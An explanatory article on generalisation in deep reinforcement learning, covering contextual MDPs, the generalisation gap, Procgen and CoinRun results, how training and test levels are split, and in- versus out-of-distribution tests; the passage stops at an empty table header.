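# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: training tasks, test tasks and the distance between them

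## What does it mean for a trained policy to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. The method has produced a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube and programs that beat professional Go players. Generalisation is a trained program's ability to do well in circumstances that its training did not contain, such as a new level of a game or a floor with less friction. Researchers study it because programs with excellent training scores often fail after quite small changes to their surroundings.

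### Agent, environment and return

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses grid mazes in which an agent, the decision-maker, looks for objects that carry positive reward and avoids objects that carry negative reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as moving to a neighbouring square. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then enters a new state and returns a reward, which may be zero. The state is the full description of the situation at that moment, which here consists of the walls, the remaining objects and the agent's position.

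A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It usually assigns a probability to each available action. One run through the maze is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Zhang and colleagues scaled their mazes so that the best possible return was always 2.1. Many researchers also discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37.

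The standard mathematical model of this arrangement is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R gives the reward for a move from one state to another, T(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. So if a door in the maze opens only for an agent that has picked up a key, the state has to record whether the agent holds the key. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and any randomness in the environment and the policy.

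Often the agent does not receive the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a function that maps each state to the observation the agent receives. In RandomMazes, an environment from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), mazes measure up to 25 squares across and the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around itself, so two corridors can look the same but require different turns. A policy that remembers how it arrived has an advantage, so researchers often let the policy use the whole history of the episode, for example through a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

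For a tiny maze, a policy could be a table with one row per state. The table has nothing useful in the rows for states the agent never visited, and when the input is camera images or game screens, that is almost every state. A neural network instead uses one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, for every input, so an adjustment made after one state changes what the network does in many others. This is why a network can act sensibly in a maze it wasn't trained on, though it won't necessarily do so. The weights might come to encode a rule like "go around the walls to the good object" or one like "where the top-left wall has a notch, go right four times and then down", and both rules earn 2.1 in the training maze.

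### Why the training score does not settle it

Zhang and colleagues tested how much training and test reward can differ. A random seed determined each maze, so they could use separate pools of seeds for training and testing. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, in three variants of increasing difficulty. Training reward reached the optimum in all cases, but test reward did not. Test reward rose with the number of training mazes, fell with their difficulty, and was poor in every variant for agents trained on only 10.

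In their next experiment, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, keeping the flips fixed for each maze. At a flipping probability of one half, an object's appearance carried no information about its value, so agents could not learn to perform well on the test mazes. Agents with small training sets still came close to the best possible training score, and agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes still collected a good deal of reward on them. They can only have done so by memorising individual mazes.

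Memorisation can be enough for a high score. Zhang and colleagues describe Brute, a search algorithm that looks for a high-scoring sequence of actions without ever consulting the state. At one time it outperformed the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored near the maximum on that level but often scored below a random policy on other levels.

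A more recent experiment shows the same pattern. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of Heist, a game from the Procgen suite of algorithmically generated games. The agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On held-out levels, the agents averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15, a difference well within the noise.

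### A family of environments

We need a model of many environments at once to say precisely what the agents in these experiments failed at. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides one. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender or location. These variables stay fixed during a visit, and the site may not know any of them. The paper calls such a fixed background variable the context, and defines a contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) as a set of MDPs, one per context, with the same states and actions. The context determines the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states.

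The version now in general use comes from Kirk and colleagues, who define the full state as a pair (s, c), where s is the ordinary state and c is the context. At the start of an episode, the environment draws c from a distribution p(c) and then draws a starting state that may depend on c. The transition function must not change c during the episode. Rewards, transitions, starting states and observations may all depend on c, and only the set of actions must be the same across contexts. Fixing c to one value gives a single environment, which Kirk and colleagues call a context-MDP. In the maze family, c is the seed, and each seed yields one maze.

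Hallak and colleagues warned against making the context part of the state because this produces one oversized model made of disconnected pieces. That disconnection is desirable for studying generalisation, since no sequence of moves should lead from one maze to another.

The definition does not specify whether the agent observes the context, which matters more for some families of tasks than for others. Knowing the friction of a floor could help the agent, but knowing the seed of an unfamiliar maze would hardly help, because nearby seeds do not give similar mazes. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context is a physical property such as gravity or friction, and the agent has to infer it from the effects of its actions.

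The researcher picks a training set C_train and a test set C_test from the set C of all contexts, and rescales p(c) within each so that the probabilities add up to one. The problem is then to use a limited number of steps or episodes in the training contexts to produce a policy with the highest possible expected return in the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the test contexts beforehand. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) also specifies that the agent's weights stay frozen during the test, with no gradient updates. The policy can still use memory, so one that spends its first fifty steps exploring an unknown maze and then uses what it found is still zero-shot. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn predictive models of their environments,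 describes this set-up as the usual one in current work.

The definition does not require training contexts to resemble test contexts. For example, every object in the test mazes could have the opposite value from its counterpart in training, with nothing visible to mark the change. No learning algorithm could do well there without prior knowledge of the reversal. Kirk and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems, and that a method which improves it for some families may well harm it for others. A claim that an algorithm "generalises better" is therefore incomplete without the family and the sets of training and test contexts.

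### New states and new instances

Before this framework took hold, generalisation in reinforcement learning mostly meant coping with unfamiliar states of a single MDP. This older, narrower sense is still in use. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) begins from "base generalization", which compares the returns of two policies in a single MDP after the same number of training steps. The comparison is meant to measure how well an algorithm copes with states and transitions it did not see in that limited time.

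*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the states of one environment more finely. On-policy states are those the agent meets with more than some small probability when it follows its policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach but normally does not. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions leads to from the permitted starting states. An agent placed in a corner of its training maze that its usual route never passes is in an off-policy state.

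In a CMDP, the context is part of the state, so every square of an unseen maze formally counts as a new state, just like an unvisited square of a training maze. The difference is that more exploration during training could in principle take the agent to every square of the training mazes, but never into a test maze. Results about unfamiliar states in one environment therefore do not automatically carry over to unfamiliar environments, which are the subject of most research on generalisation since about 2018.

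### The generalisation gap

The commonest single number in this research is the generalisation gap. Write J_train(π) for the expected return of a policy π over the training contexts and J_test(π) for its expected return over the test contexts. Then

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, uses the same quantity with the terms reversed, because the aim is to minimise error instead of maximising reward. A large positive gap means that performance drops outside the training contexts. A small gap is harder to interpret, as Keshari's measurements on Bigfish, another Procgen game, show.

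| Policy in Bigfish | Training levels | Test levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Standard network | 2.10 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Multi-scale network | 6.70 | 4.42 | 2.28 |

The random policy has a gap of nearly zero because it has learned nothing that could fail on new levels. With enough levels from the same generator, its gap would shrink to zero. The multi-scale network, which combines image features at several resolutions, has by far the largest gap and the best test return. Ranking the three policies from smallest gap to largest would therefore order them from worst test return to best. Each trained network's figures are averages of only three training runs, so the decimals are not very reliable, but the ordering is not in doubt.

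Keshari proposes measuring a random policy on both the training and test levels and judging every gap against those scores. In Bigfish, the standard network beats random play by 1.20 in training and 0.38 on the test levels, so it keeps about a third of its advantage. The multi-scale network beats random play by 5.80 and 3.58, so it keeps roughly three fifths. By this measure, the multi-scale network also generalises better in relative terms, even though its gap is larger.

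A competent policy can also have a gap near zero. In Starpilot, a shooting game, Keshari's agents averaged 18.12 on training levels and 18.35 on test levels, while random play scored 1.67. Longer training, with more copies of the game running in parallel, raised the averages to 29.98 and 27.87. The gap grew from about zero to 2.11, while the test return rose by about half.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the random policy but still see a use for the gap. Suppose algorithm A has a higher test return than algorithm B but also a much larger gap. Someone about to deploy one of them in a new setting might prefer B, because its performance there is less likely to fall far short of its training performance. This is reasonable where an unexpected drop in performance is worse than mediocre results, but it assumes that a gap measured on one test set is informative about the next setting,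 and it does not rule out that B simply performs badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues advise judging algorithms by test return first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties. They also caution that the size of the gap may mean little where rewards are not comparable between the training and test contexts, since easier test levels would hide a real failure to generalise.

The π in the formula can refer to two different policies, because a trained network outputs probabilities and one can either sample actions from them or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari found that the same networks averaged 5.93 on test levels when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one, while random play scored 1.17. Generalisation gaps are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with the rule used to choose actions.

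### Two meanings of "task"

The word "task" causes much confusion in this literature because its meaning varies between papers. For Kirk and colleagues, a task is a single context-MDP, such as one maze with its walls in place. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) describes a benchmark with four tasks, one for each maze size from 9 × 9 to 15 × 15, with a new random layout in every episode. Kirk and colleagues would count each of these four tasks as thousands of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also use the word broadly, defining a task as an MDP together with a distribution over starting states. Since a maze's seed sets its starting state, a single task in their sense includes the entire collection of mazes.

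"The agent generalises to new tasks" may mean that it solved another maze from the same generator, or that it learned mazes and then coped with a different game, which would be a far stronger result. Calling a single maze an instance and the collection a task family helps avoid this ambiguity. Where a family ends is partly the researcher's choice. For example, Kirk and colleagues treat a robot simulator and the physical world as one family, with some contexts simulated and others real. They also don't count every random number as a context. If the floor of a maze is slippery and the agent sometimes slides, each slide is random variation within one instance, so a policy tested on a new sequence of slides is still being tested on the same maze.

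## How are training and test instances separated?

To test whether a policy generalises, an experimenter has to produce many instances of a task family and keep some of them out of training. One way to produce them is to give a random seed, which is an integer, to a program that chooses everything about the instance, including where the walls go, which enemies appear and when, and what the background looks like. The experimenter picks the seed but has no other control over the instance. The other way is to set the features directly, for example a friction coefficient of 0.6 and four obstacles. Kirk and colleagues call the first kind of environment procedurally generated and the second kind controllable.

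Experimenters can vary seeds to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it copes with new levels from the same generator, or vary parameters to find out which change breaks the policy and how large the change must be. Parameters can be continuous values, like friction, ordered counts, like the number of enemies, or unordered choices, like a colour scheme. When a parameter lies on a scale, one can test between the training values (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), as the next section discusses. Seeds do not allow such tests, because nearby seeds do not give similar levels.

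In their 2021 survey, Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation, of which 21 used seeds, often alongside parameters. Of the 55, 42 varied the starting arrangement between instances, but only 19 varied the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. The survey attributes this to engineering, because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator whose physics can be adjusted. Researchers therefore know more about generalisation to new layouts and appearances than to new dynamics.

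### Three ways to divide the seeds

Seeds have no structure, so the only real choice in dividing them is how many the agent may train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols.

The harshest split trains an agent on a single instance and tests it on the whole range. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that used it, and thought this was probably because it is so difficult. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which tries to predict from a network's weights how well it will generalise, trained each of its Minigrid agents on one small grid world for 2 million steps and tested it on 1,000 unseen ones. It used a single training environment to get a wide spread of scores, including zeros, because agents trained on several would all have scored close to the average.

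An experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this protocol. The agents trained on levels in a fixed order, as in an ordinary video game, and reached each new level only by completing the one before. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with levels in random order then showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

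The second protocol trains agents on a small set of seeds and again tests them on the full range. The set has no fixed size, but it must be small enough that an agent could do well on it and still fail elsewhere. In some games, several thousand levels is still small enough. Most of the results below come from this protocol, because it measures how much an agent learns from limited variety. Kirk and colleagues call this context efficiency, by analogy with sample efficiency, which concerns the number of training steps.

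The third protocol reserves some seeds for testing and allows training on all the others, so the agent meets a new instance in practically every episode and can't benefit from memorising levels. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation, but they would make it the default for reinforcement learning as a whole, replacing the older practice of testing an agent in the environment it trained in. It can't replace the second protocol, however. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that well-chosen training settings may speed up learning on unlimited levels but do little for an agent that has only 500.

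### CoinRun

The 2018 paper just mentioned introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built for the second protocol. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with chasms, saws and moving enemies in between. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the character takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. Average return is therefore a success rate, but it can't show whether the agent is seeking the coin or just heading right. Researchers later made a variant with a moved coin to test this. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and the obstacles. There are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

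The experiment used nine training sets, eight with between 100 and 16,000 levels and one with no limit. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with few levels replayed each of them far more often. The researchers repeated everything five times with new training sets and measured each final success rate over 10,000 episodes. They compared two convolutional networks, the usual type for images: a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one, IMPALA, with fifteen layers. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the training sets.

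| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks are nearly perfect on those levels but fail on a third of new ones. More training levels help both, but IMPALA gains much more, going from no better than the small network at 100 levels to 17 points better at 4,000. An experimenter who compared them only at 100 levels would have concluded that the choice of network does not affect generalisation. A result from this protocol therefore holds for a particular number of training levels and may not hold for another.

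The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the generator. In RandomMazes, the maze environment from the same paper, IMPALA with an added memory component reached 68% on new mazes after training on 1,000, and 87% after training on 16,000. The test score matched the training score, at 99%, only after training on 128,000 mazes.

### Procgen

Results from one game might reflect quirks of its generator, so Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a suite of 16 games including CoinRun. Each game is a separate task family with its own generator. All use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, so the same network and learning algorithm can train on every game without adjustment.

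The suite has an easy and a hard mode, each with a recommended protocol for measuring generalisation. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. Training on one game with a graphics processor took 3 hours in easy mode and about 24 hours in hard mode. Both modes test on the full distribution of levels. This includes the training levels, but they are such a tiny share that they hardly affect the average. Some researchers exclude them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on an unlimited sequence of levels from seed 200 upwards.

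Cobbe and colleagues trained agents in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test returns. Testing every new method across this range would take too much computation, so the recommended protocol uses a single set size of 500 levels, which is around where test returns begin to rise. This is sensible for comparing methods, but a score at 500 levels can't be used to predict how steeply a method would improve with more.

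In many of the games, the training return also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with many coins per level, the average training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the easier levels in a varied set, where the agent learns skills that it then uses on harder ones. If they are right, adding levels makes memorising less useful and also makes the game easier to learn, and either effect can raise the test return.

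### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Returns in different games are on different scales, so researchers usually convert them to a normalised score before averaging:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R is the policy's average return. R_max is the highest achievable return or an estimate of it, and R_min is the return of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. Many papers then report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs have less influence.

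By this measure, one of the strongest recent results comes from Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. They changed the image resolution and the network but kept the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is the standard choice on Procgen and limits how far each update can change the policy. The original network, IMPALA, passes every position in its final feature maps to the next layer, so that layer grows with the square of the image's width. Impoola, a modified version, averages each map down to one number, so the layer stays the same size. With images of 112 × 112 pixels and a widened Impoola network, the test score in easy mode reached 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the best setting of IMPALA.

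In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) present HYPER++, an agent whose network represents game states internally in a curved space that has room for tree-like structures. With PPO, it scored 0.40, against 0.35 for an otherwise similar agent that used flat geometry.

Neither result exceeds an older one. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the agent its last 16 frames instead of one and used a wider network that processes space and time together. They trained it with VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore more effectively than PPO.

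| Source | Agent | Interquartile mean on test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Jesson and Jiang | VSOP, one frame | 0.43 |
| Jesson and Jiang | VSOP, 16 frames, wider network | 0.70 |
| Klein and colleagues | PPO with HYPER++ | 0.40 |
| Trumpp and colleagues | PPO, original network, best setting | 0.527 |
| Trumpp and colleagues | PPO, Impoola, 112 × 112 images | 0.674 |

All five agents trained for 25 million steps on each of the 16 games. The difference between 0.674 and 0.70 is too small to rank the two best, because the experiments differ in so many other ways. Their improvements also might not add up. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO a stack of eight frames and the same type of network, it did not benefit as VSOP had, and it got worse in some games.

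Agents still score lower on new levels than on training levels. Trumpp and colleagues' agents scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels in most configurations, and even the best lost roughly a quarter of its score on new levels. Raising the image resolution from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 narrowed the gap from about 0.3 to 0.23. Almost all of the reduction came from better test scores, because training scores had little room to improve.

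Scores from different papers need some care, partly because a normalised score of 0 can be well above chance. Klein and colleagues and Trumpp and colleagues both describe 0 as random performance, but in CoinRun's easy mode it corresponds to an R_min of 5 out of a possible 10, because a policy that can't see the game can still learn a routine that often works. An agent that scores 0 there has therefore shown no sign of using what it sees. Keshari measured truly random play in that game at 3.28, a normalised score of −0.34.

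Other papers use a different scale. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each score by PPO's score in the same game, so its figures can't go in the table above. It also reports that its implementation of one published method beat the original test scores by about 10%, while its implementation of another scored below the original results for that method. A 10% gap between two implementations of the same method is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

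Papers have departed further from the original settings in hard mode. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the averaging network, used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept the 500 levels but used eight games and 50 million steps. Some Procgen scores also come from training levels. The main results table in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) gives returns on the 200 training levels, half of them easy and half hard. Reporting training returns is a legitimate way to study learning, but they are not evidence of generalisation.

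Projects also differ in when they measure test performance. Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which tested on held-out levels. Six of the eleven reported a running average of test episodes collected during training. This average mixes results from several successive versions of the policy, so it may not match the performance of any single version.

### How many test levels are enough?

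A generator can supply as many test levels as anyone wants, but running them takes time, and some experiments use only a hundred or so. The cost in precision is easy to calculate when each level ends in success or failure. If a policy's true success rate is p and the test uses n independently drawn levels, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a success rate of 80% on 100 levels, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The standard error falls to 0.8 points with 2,500 levels and to 0.4 points with the 10,000 episodes of the CoinRun experiment.

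Comparing two policies is harder, because both measurements contain error. Suppose one policy's true success rate is 80% and the other's is 84%, and each is tested on its own random levels. The true difference is twice the standard error of the measured difference only at about 700 levels per policy. Testing both on the same levels usually helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Replaying the same 100 levels many times helps much less. It averages out the randomness in the policy's actions, but those levels may still be easier or harder than the rest.

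Procgen picks its evaluation levels at random unless the user fixes the seed for that choice, so testing the same network twice means testing it on different levels. Keshari compared two types of network on Heist, a game of locks and keys, using the same weights on three separate draws of 128 episodes each. The difference in test return had a p-value of 0.028 on one draw, which most researchers would call significant, and 0.27 on another. To address this, Keshari fixed the seed of every draw and averaged over all three.

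More test levels can't remove the variation between training runs, so even a precise test score from a single run is weak evidence about a method. In the CoinRun experiment, the test scores of IMPALA agents trained on 100 levels had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the five runs, about four times the sampling error from 10,000 test episodes. Each run had its own training set and random starting weights, and some sets of 100 levels were presumably more instructive than others.

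### Tuning on the test levels

Sampling error becomes a bias when researchers use test scores to make decisions, such as how to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Suppose a researcher tries five settings that are equally good, measures each on a fresh draw of 100 test levels and reports the best score. With a standard error of 4 points, that score will on average be almost 5 points too high. Larger tests reduce this error but leave another, because the chosen settings now suit the test levels, which were supposed to represent levels that nobody had seen.

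In supervised learning, researchers usually choose settings such as the learning rate using a third set of examples, the validation set. Cobbe and colleagues specified training and test levels for Procgen but no validation levels, and researchers often do not report how they chose their settings. In *Impoola*, Trumpp and colleagues tried five learning rates, but their account of the search does not specify whether they chose between them using training or test levels. Jesson and Jiang note that some earlier researchers tuned settings separately for each game, whereas they themselves used the same settings for every game. Tuning separately for each of Procgen's 16 games gives researchers 16 chances to benefit from luck and makes their scores hard to compare with those of methods tested with the same settings throughout.

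When levels are generated from seeds, creating a validation set takes almost no effort. A researcher could train on seeds 0 to 199, tune on the next thousand and keep the test seeds untouched until the end. But a protocol with 200 training levels is meant to measure what can be learned from 200 levels, and a researcher who tunes on a thousand more has used information from 1,200. A strict version would take the validation levels out of the 200, leaving fewer for training.

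### Unsolvable and duplicate levels

Level generators can produce unsolvable levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. Much of the design work went into making levels solvable. In Climber, the generator never puts an enemy where it would make the level impossible. In Jumper, it roughens long vertical walls so the character can find a foothold.

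If 1% of levels are impossible, average success can't exceed 99% in training or testing. This matters little for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time, but more for one close to that limit. Impossible levels matter far more when a policy is scored by its worst result. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) gives each policy its lowest score over a number of seeds, so that one lucky starting position can't inflate the result. With 100 seeds and 1% of levels impossible, there would be a 63% chance of drawing at least one impossible level, and every policy would then get a failing score. The paper's generators therefore exclude unwinnable levels.

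The opposite fault is a test level that is nearly the same as a training level. Two different seeds can produce the same level, even though they generate different random numbers. RandomMazes draws the side of each maze from 3 to 25 squares, and its wall-building algorithm can produce at most 192 layouts on a 3 × 3 grid. A training set of 16,000 mazes contains roughly 700 of that size, so most of the smallest test mazes will have layouts the agent has already seen. The effect on the average test score is slight, because only about one maze in 23 is that small and larger mazes have far more possible layouts. The overlap in other games is hard to judge. Cobbe and colleagues don't report how closely Procgen's test levels resemble its training levels, and measuring this would first require a definition of resemblance.

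### Seeds that hide what varies

Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of its training levels and 80% of new ones. Because one seed controls everything in a level, the new levels differ in layout, background, artwork and enemy placement all at once, and the score doesn't show which of these differences caused the failures. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of purely seed-based benchmarks. To find the cause, a researcher must label the generated levels by hand or modify the generator to expose its internal choices, and controlling those choices is often more work than recording them.

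Environments controlled only by parameters have the opposite problem. Changing friction, mass and colour rarely produces as much variety as a maze generator. Kirk and colleagues note that generating from seeds is often the only good way to get a large range of layouts, and they recommend combining seeds with parameters. Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, generates its floor plans from a seed but lets the researcher choose the visual style. In MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack, the researcher can specify the parts of a level that matter to the experiment and leave the rest to the generator.

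A combined environment allows a simple factorial experiment. Researchers can train an agent on 500 floor plans in one visual style, then test it on all four combinations of old or new plans and the old or a new style. If the score drops only when the style changes, the agent has learned to navigate but depends on the look of the walls. If it drops only when the plans change, the agent has memorised routes. A benchmark with seeds alone would combine both failures in one score. Trumpp and colleagues used the same principle in 2026 in Procgen-HD, an extension of Procgen that adds image resolution as a parameter and leaves the game rules and level generation unchanged, so they could attribute the change in test scores to resolution.

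The extra control has two drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues warn that a flexible environment lets different groups test on subtly different divisions, some of which may favour one method, and they ask researchers to state exactly which division they used. Measuring performance at each setting of a parameter also requires more test levels. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, a thousand levels give a standard error of about 1.3 points. If those levels are split over ten settings, each setting has only 100 levels and a standard error of 4 points.

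## When is a test instance in-distribution, and when is it out-of-distribution?

A test instance is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training instances, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The label depends on how the instance was produced, so two identical instances can be labelled differently. Suppose the generator that supplied the training mazes also produces a test maze with one very long corridor. That maze is in-distribution, even if it looks unusual. If a researcher draws an identical maze by hand because long corridors seem likely to cause trouble, the hand-drawn maze is out-of-distribution, although any policy will perform equally well in both. A single maze therefore can't be labelled without specifying both the distribution it came from and the training distribution.

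It can be hard to say what the training distribution is. An agent in Procgen's easy mode trains on 200 levels, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sample from the full range of seeds. Under that definition, new Procgen levels are in-distribution. If the training distribution were uniform over only those 200 seeds, almost every test level would be out-of-distribution, and the term would just mean "new". For a large language model, it may be impossible to identify the distribution, because the pretraining data are mostly unknown to outsiders.

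Calling a test out-of-distribution also doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the starting states, observations, dynamics or rewards may differ, or several of these at once. For example, icy ground and red lighting could both be out-of-distribution for a walking robot, but it might cope with one and fall over in the other.

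### Outside the support, or only rare

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of contexts it can produce. A context outside the training support could not have come up in training, while a rare context inside it could have but probably didn't. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tests one racing policy on 100 vehicles that were not used in its training. The training and test contexts form separate subsets, with a uniform distribution over each, so every test context lies outside the training support.

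A test can also be out-of-distribution even if every instance in it could have appeared in training, because the two distributions can give the same instances different probabilities. Suppose training draws floor friction uniformly from 0.5 to 1.1, and the policy succeeds in 95% of episodes when friction is above 0.6 but in only 50% when it is below. Its average success rate in training is 5/6 × 95% + 1/6 × 50% = 87.5%. On a test that draws friction only from 0.5 to 0.6, its success rate is 50%.

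In principle, one could have predicted that drop from the training results. Write p_train(c) and p_test(c) for the probabilities of context c, and J(π, c) for the policy's expected return there. If p_train(c) is positive wherever p_test(c) is, then

J_test(π) = Σ_c p_train(c) · [p_test(c) / p_train(c)] · J(π, c).

The fraction gives more weight to contexts that are more common in the test than in training. For contexts outside the training support, its denominator is zero, and reweighting training results cannot estimate the returns there.

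The formula holds for rare contexts but is of little practical use there. If floor friction followed a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, a value above 1.2 would occur about once in 32,000 episodes. More likely than not, a training run of 15,000 episodes would contain no such floor. The policy would then have had no more training on it than on a floor outside the support, even though it is inside.

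In some experiments, the test tasks shift gradually from in-distribution to out-of-distribution. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), obstacles and goals tend to lie near the centre in training tasks and near the edge in test tasks. The overlap between the two distributions vanishes only as a parameter α goes to infinity. While they overlap, a task with a goal near the edge might be an ordinary test task or an unusual training task, and we couldn't tell which from the task alone.

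### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

When contexts are numbers, a test context can also be classified by whether it lies between the training contexts or beyond them. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call a test interpolation if all its contexts fall within the limits of the training set, and extrapolation if they all fall outside. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* illustrates interpolation with a chessboard. If training goals appear only on black squares, a goal on a white square is new but has training goals on every side. The experiment therefore separates centre from edge instead.

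When tasks vary in two or more parameters, a test can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. In each of their training instances, either gravity is 1 and friction is between 0.5 and 1, or friction is 1 and gravity is between 0.5 and 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because training covers that combination. A test with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because each value is within its training range but the two never occur together in training. A test with friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5 is extrapolation, because friction is outside its training range, although gravity is not.

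Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation as testing inside the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This doesn't match their example, because the convex hull of two adjacent sides of a square is only a triangle. Here the triangle contains the points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it includes (0.8, 0.8) but not (0.5, 0.5). Defining the category as combinations of values that the agent has met separately fits the example, because it covers the whole square.

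A policy trained on low friction and low gravity separately might learn to take short steps on slippery floors and to push off gently in low gravity, but no training episode rewards any particular response to both at once. Kirk and colleagues expect a test that combines them to be easier if friction and gravity vary together during training, even over a narrow range.

Interpolation can be hard even with a single parameter. Ndir and colleagues include MountainCar, in which a car must climb a steep hill, with both positive and negative engine power. Negative power reverses the effect of the controls, so the correct action flips at zero, where the engine does nothing. A context between two contexts seen in training may therefore require behaviour that suits neither of them.

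### The verdict depends on the coordinates

These categories depend on which numbers describe an instance. On a level floor, the greatest friction force on an object is its mass times the friction coefficient times gravity, so a researcher could reasonably describe the same instances by gravity and the product of friction and gravity. In the training set above, both quantities range from 0.5 to 1.

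| Friction, gravity | Judged by friction and gravity | Product, gravity | Judged by product and gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
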